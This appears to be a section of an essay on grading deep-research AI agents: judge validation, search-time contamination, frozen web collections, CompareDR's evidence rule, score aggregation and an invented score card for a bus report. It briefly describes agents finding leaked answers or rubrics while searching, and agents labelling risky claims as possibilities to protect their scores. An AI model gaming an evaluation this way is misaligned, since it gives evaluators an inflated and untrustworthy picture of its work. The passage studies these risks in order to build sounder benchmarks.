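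A judge should pass an acceptance test with planted errors of each important type before anyone relies on it. This is demanding, since all 14 judges in REFLECT scored the original report above the damaged copy in fewer than half of the pairs. The test should also include harmless paraphrases, so that a judge can't pass by rejecting every edit. It also has to be large enough to estimate the judge's detection rate precisely. If a judge catches 36 of 40 planted reversals, its measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%.

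Experts should then review a random sample of real marks. NAAIMES describes checking automated scores against human judgement as one of the most important steps in moving away from human grading. Experts should give their own mark before seeing the judge's, so that its explanation doesn't sway them. Even if an expert checks 60 claims that the judge accepted and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 5% (a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the sample size).

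The standard also has to protect its tasks, because agents can find published answers while they search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with medical exam questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. In one benchmark, the agent's searches turned up the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. For 60% of a 100-question sample from another benchmark, Google's agent visited pages containing both the question and its answer. The researchers estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%. A report is harder to copy than an exam answer, but an agent that found a published rubric could write its report to satisfy each item.

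Hiding the tasks is the obvious remedy, but outsiders can't verify marks on tasks they can't see. A benchmark's operators could show the current tasks to an independent auditor, then publish those tasks with all their marks once new tasks replace them.

Finally, graders need to archive the evidence. Copyright may prevent them from republishing web pages, as it did for *FVA-RAG* (2025), a system for reducing false statements. Its evaluation instead records a cryptographic hash of each file of search results. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes with almost any change to the file. Auditors can use it to check that they have the same file, but they can't recreate the file from it, so somebody still has to keep a copy for them to inspect.

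### A frozen collection or the live web?

The web changes between tests. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reran three models on its unsolved biomedical questions after five days. Scores on single questions moved little on average, but 46.5% of the items near the pass mark switched between pass and fail, as did 17 of 49 that had looked like clear failures. The paper attributes this to changes in live services and the models' erratic use of tools, and withdraws an earlier estimate that about 86% of the results would hold.

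*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers a free search service over two fixed copies of parts of the web, one with about 87 million English pages from 2022 and another with over 180 million from late 2024. Because the copies don't change as the web does, the same query returns the same results each time. The service also supplies the archived text of every page, so graders can check a citation even after the original has disappeared.

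People can check the evidence in a smaller collection. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to look for pages that supported the answers to the 1,266 BrowseComp questions. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 gave no usable evidence and 137 with a page they couldn't download. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the rest, after which 830 questions remained. The final collection has 100,195 documents, including many that look relevant but don't contain the answer.

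With the documents fixed, the researchers could change one part of an agent at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with an older keyword search and 70.1% with a search based on embeddings. In a test on the live web, researchers could easily attribute this 14-point difference to the wrong part of the agent.

A frozen collection also makes omissions measurable, because its designers know what a careful agent could have found.

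A fixed copy of the web is less realistic than the live web. A copy from 2024 can't support a question about this year's bus subsidies, and dropping questions with pages that won't download makes a collection tidier than the web. In *DR³-Eval*, Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) recover some realism by giving each task its own fixed collection, which mixes outdated, one-sided and inaccurate pages with useful ones. But they rejected 105 of 280 candidate tasks because the tasks had several plausible interpretations or no unique path to a solution. Arden's question, which has several good answers, would probably have failed that filter.

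The choice between commercial search and a frozen collection of pages affects some scores more than others. Ning and colleagues ran five systems with both their usual commercial search and the frozen pages, and the systems ranked in mostly the same order. GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, covered 60.6% of the expected points with commercial search and 64.7% with the frozen pages. The frozen pages may have had an advantage because the expected points came from them. On individual questions, citation scores from the two settings hardly matched, so an agent can score well on a question in one setting and poorly in the other.

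Verifiability, however, requires only that others can retrace how a mark was reached, even if they can't repeat the agent's run. If a grader saves every page an agent opened on the live web, others can check the marks against those pages. The grader must also save the pages from its own search for missing facts, since the agent's pages can't show what it overlooked. *DREAM* accepts less consistency in exchange for current evidence, and an archive would recover part of that consistency. A developer could use a frozen collection to compare versions of an agent, and archived live runs to find out how it performs on the real web.

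### How CompareDR lets evidence change a mark

Saved pages help only if readers can see how they affected the score. Under CompareDR's unusually strict rule, new evidence may change a mark only by changing a factual premise the mark depended on.

People reviewed and fixed 1,099 criteria before grading began. Of these, 776 apply to a single report and 323 to a comparison of two. For a single report, the judge gives each criterion a mark from 1 to 5 with a reason. If a doubtful fact could change the mark, the judge quotes the passage and explains what depends on it. A separate model then checks the pages cited in that passage and searches further if necessary. The judge reviews its mark after this check, and to change it must name the premise that changed, the effect on the mark and the evidence. If the question remains open, the mark stays. A page that won't load doesn't count as proof that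 a claim is false.

One report on removing alcohol from wine described a machine called a spinning cone column but cited a study of GoLo, a different process. The report's evidence mark fell from 4 to 3 after the check revealed the mismatch. In another case, the mark rose from 4 to 5 after a check confirmed a technical explanation. The rule stops a judge from changing a mark merely because it has reread the report, and it gives anyone who objects a single premise to dispute.

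Pairwise comparisons work similarly. The judge sees matching passages from both reports along with any evidence about them, and it makes each comparison in both orders. To compare readability, it reads both reports in full.

CompareDR agreed with 69 of 80 human preferences both with and without its evidence checks. A simple prompt that compared whole reports agreed with 67, a gap that could easily be chance. But this was a poor test of the checks. The preferences came from one member of the project team, who received the request and the two reports. Unless that person also opened the sources, finding a bad citation would not have helped a judge match their preferences.

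Wu and colleagues also made an improved, a worsened and an equivalent version of each of 40 reports, and tested whether scores moved in the right direction.

| Version of the report | CompareDR | RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 32 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Worsened | 19 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Equivalent | 26 of 39 | 17 of 39 |

CompareDR was much better at recognising improvements, but it missed more than half of the worsened reports. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoff for a tie using the same reports. The two methods also used different judges. The edits mostly changed analysis and presentation and kept the facts, so the experiment can't show whether CompareDR catches false claims.

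CompareDR is closer to being verifiable than to being acceptably accurate. Wu and colleagues keep the prompts, raw judgements, sources and failure logs, and their scripts can recalculate the scores offline. They also disclose that they never recorded the exact wording of one revised request, and that some checks wrongly lowered marks because a source was inaccessible. The method uses a lot of compute. Recorded use for 360 reports was 688 million tokens, or about 1.9 million per report.

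### Averages, minimums and separate scores

If a report has a score $s_i$ on each of $n$ requirements, a standard can average the scores or set a minimum $t_i$ for each:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \text{pass if } s_i \ge t_i \text{ for every } i$$

An average lets a high score on one requirement make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable between readability and depth, but neither should make up for a false claim that a decision depends on. DRBench Pro uses a geometric mean for breadth and depth, which penalises imbalance, but only mildly when all the scores are fairly high.

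If a standard sets a minimum for one quality, strength in another can't make up for falling below it. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) gives a report points for a claim only if the cited evidence adequately supports it. *rTaste* gives 0 to any experiment with invalid evidence, however interesting the idea.

But minimums magnify small errors. A slight change in a score near the pass mark can reverse the verdict, as it did for almost half of the borderline items in *OpenBioRQ*. Requiring every central claim to pass also risks failing sound reports. If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct claims, a sound report with five central claims has a $0.9^5$, or about 59%, chance of passing. A person should therefore review each failure before it counts.

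Separate scores keep the most information. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small language model write cited briefs, either from papers it had retrieved itself or from a list of the right papers. When the model saw only 400 characters of each paper, its sources supported 45% of its cited claims with the papers it had retrieved and 37% with the right papers. By citation support alone, the briefs with worse sources score higher. Chaganti also multiplies citation support by the share of the right papers that the brief cites. On that measure the retrieved papers score 0.18 and the right papers 0.23, which reverses the order, so neither number is enough alone.

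### A score card for Arden

Here is how a grader who knows about the grid company's letter might fill in a card for the Arden report. The counts are invented.

| Requirement | Items that pass | Share | Central item that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 190 of 200 | 95% | Replacing the whole fleet will save money |
| Citation support | 46 of 50 | 92% | The link for the twelve-year battery life |
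| Coverage | 19 of 20 | 95% | The limit of six buses a night |
| Validity at the stated date | 38 of 40 | 95% | None |
| Soundness of inference | 9 of 10 | 90% | The step from cheaper kilometres to overall savings |
| Honest uncertainty | 16 of 20 | 80% | A firm two-year timetable, although the agent never checked the depot's power supply |
| Fit to the request | 2 of 2 | 100% | None |

The report's average is high, at 92.4%, and its geometric mean is 92.2%. It would also pass a minimum of 75% on every requirement, because its lowest share is 80%. The problem is that all 200 claims count equally. Correcting the claim about savings would raise the truth score by only half a point, but it might reverse the council's decision.

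The report would fail under a rule that allows no central item to fail, and the council would have five specific things to resolve. The reversed comparison between hills and valleys would count as a lesser error, although a council about to assign buses to routes might well consider it central.

The card also depends on what the grader knows. A grader without the letter would give the report 100% for coverage. Publishing the list of essential facts at least gives the grid company, or anyone else who knows more, a chance to notice what is missing.

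### Would such a standard reward dull reports?

This card doesn't measure much of what makes a report valuable. Suppose another agent notices that a factory next to Arden's depot uses little power at night, and suggests asking whether the buses could share its connection. That idea isn't on any list of essential facts, so it earns nothing for coverage, and every statement about the factory adds a claim that could fail. Repeating well-known facts about buses would be safer for the report's score.

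NAAIMES warns that automation favours qualities that machines can score easily, and that graders may end up measuring a convenient substitute for what they care about. Training on such a score would push agents further towards cautious reports. The objection is strong against a standard that counts only checkable items, but it doesn't show that insight can't be checked at all.

Graders can score part of insight item by item. *RubricAtlas* separates analyses that most expert reports of a type contain from those that set reports apart, so an agent can earn credit for going beyond the usual. These items still won't cover an idea no expert has had. For such ideas, graders can compare whole reports and quote the passages that decided their choice, as CompareDR requires. Its judge agreed with the one human reviewer more often on reasoning (78.75%) than on evidence (58.75%), so insight isn't necessarily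 harder to agree on than evidence, although a single reviewer is weak support for that conclusion.

Adding the two kinds of quality into one score has the same problem as averaging, because high marks on some items can hide failures on others. *TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades scientific discovery agents on 29 items and gives 45 of 100 points to evidence that others can audit. Ten of those points are for whether the central results can be reproduced, and eight are for whether the evidence supports the claims. A report that got no points for either but full marks elsewhere would still score 82.

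A better combination would be the card, with its central failures listed, and a separate judgement of insight, usefulness and readability, published side by side. The graders making that judgement would give their reasons and say what kind of reader they are. The suggestion about the factory could then earn credit in the judgement. The card would cover only whether the report presents the suggestion as a possibility and gets the known facts right, so an agent could include bold ideas as long as it labelled them.

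Agents could abuse the labels by calling every risky claim a possibility. The requirement for honest uncertainty limits this because it penalises doubt about well-established facts, and a recommendation that rests entirely on possibilities would look weak. The standard is harder to use in training, which usually needs a single reward. A developer could use the judgement of insight as the reward and set it to zero when a central claim fails, but then some sound reports would get zero because of the verifier's mistakes, and nobody can review thousands of failures by hand.

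Two results also take more work to produce than one, and a company can advertise whichever is higher. A benchmark's maintainers could discourage this by printing both results in every ranking and not calculating a total. Some readers would average them anyway, but they would also see the list of central failures.
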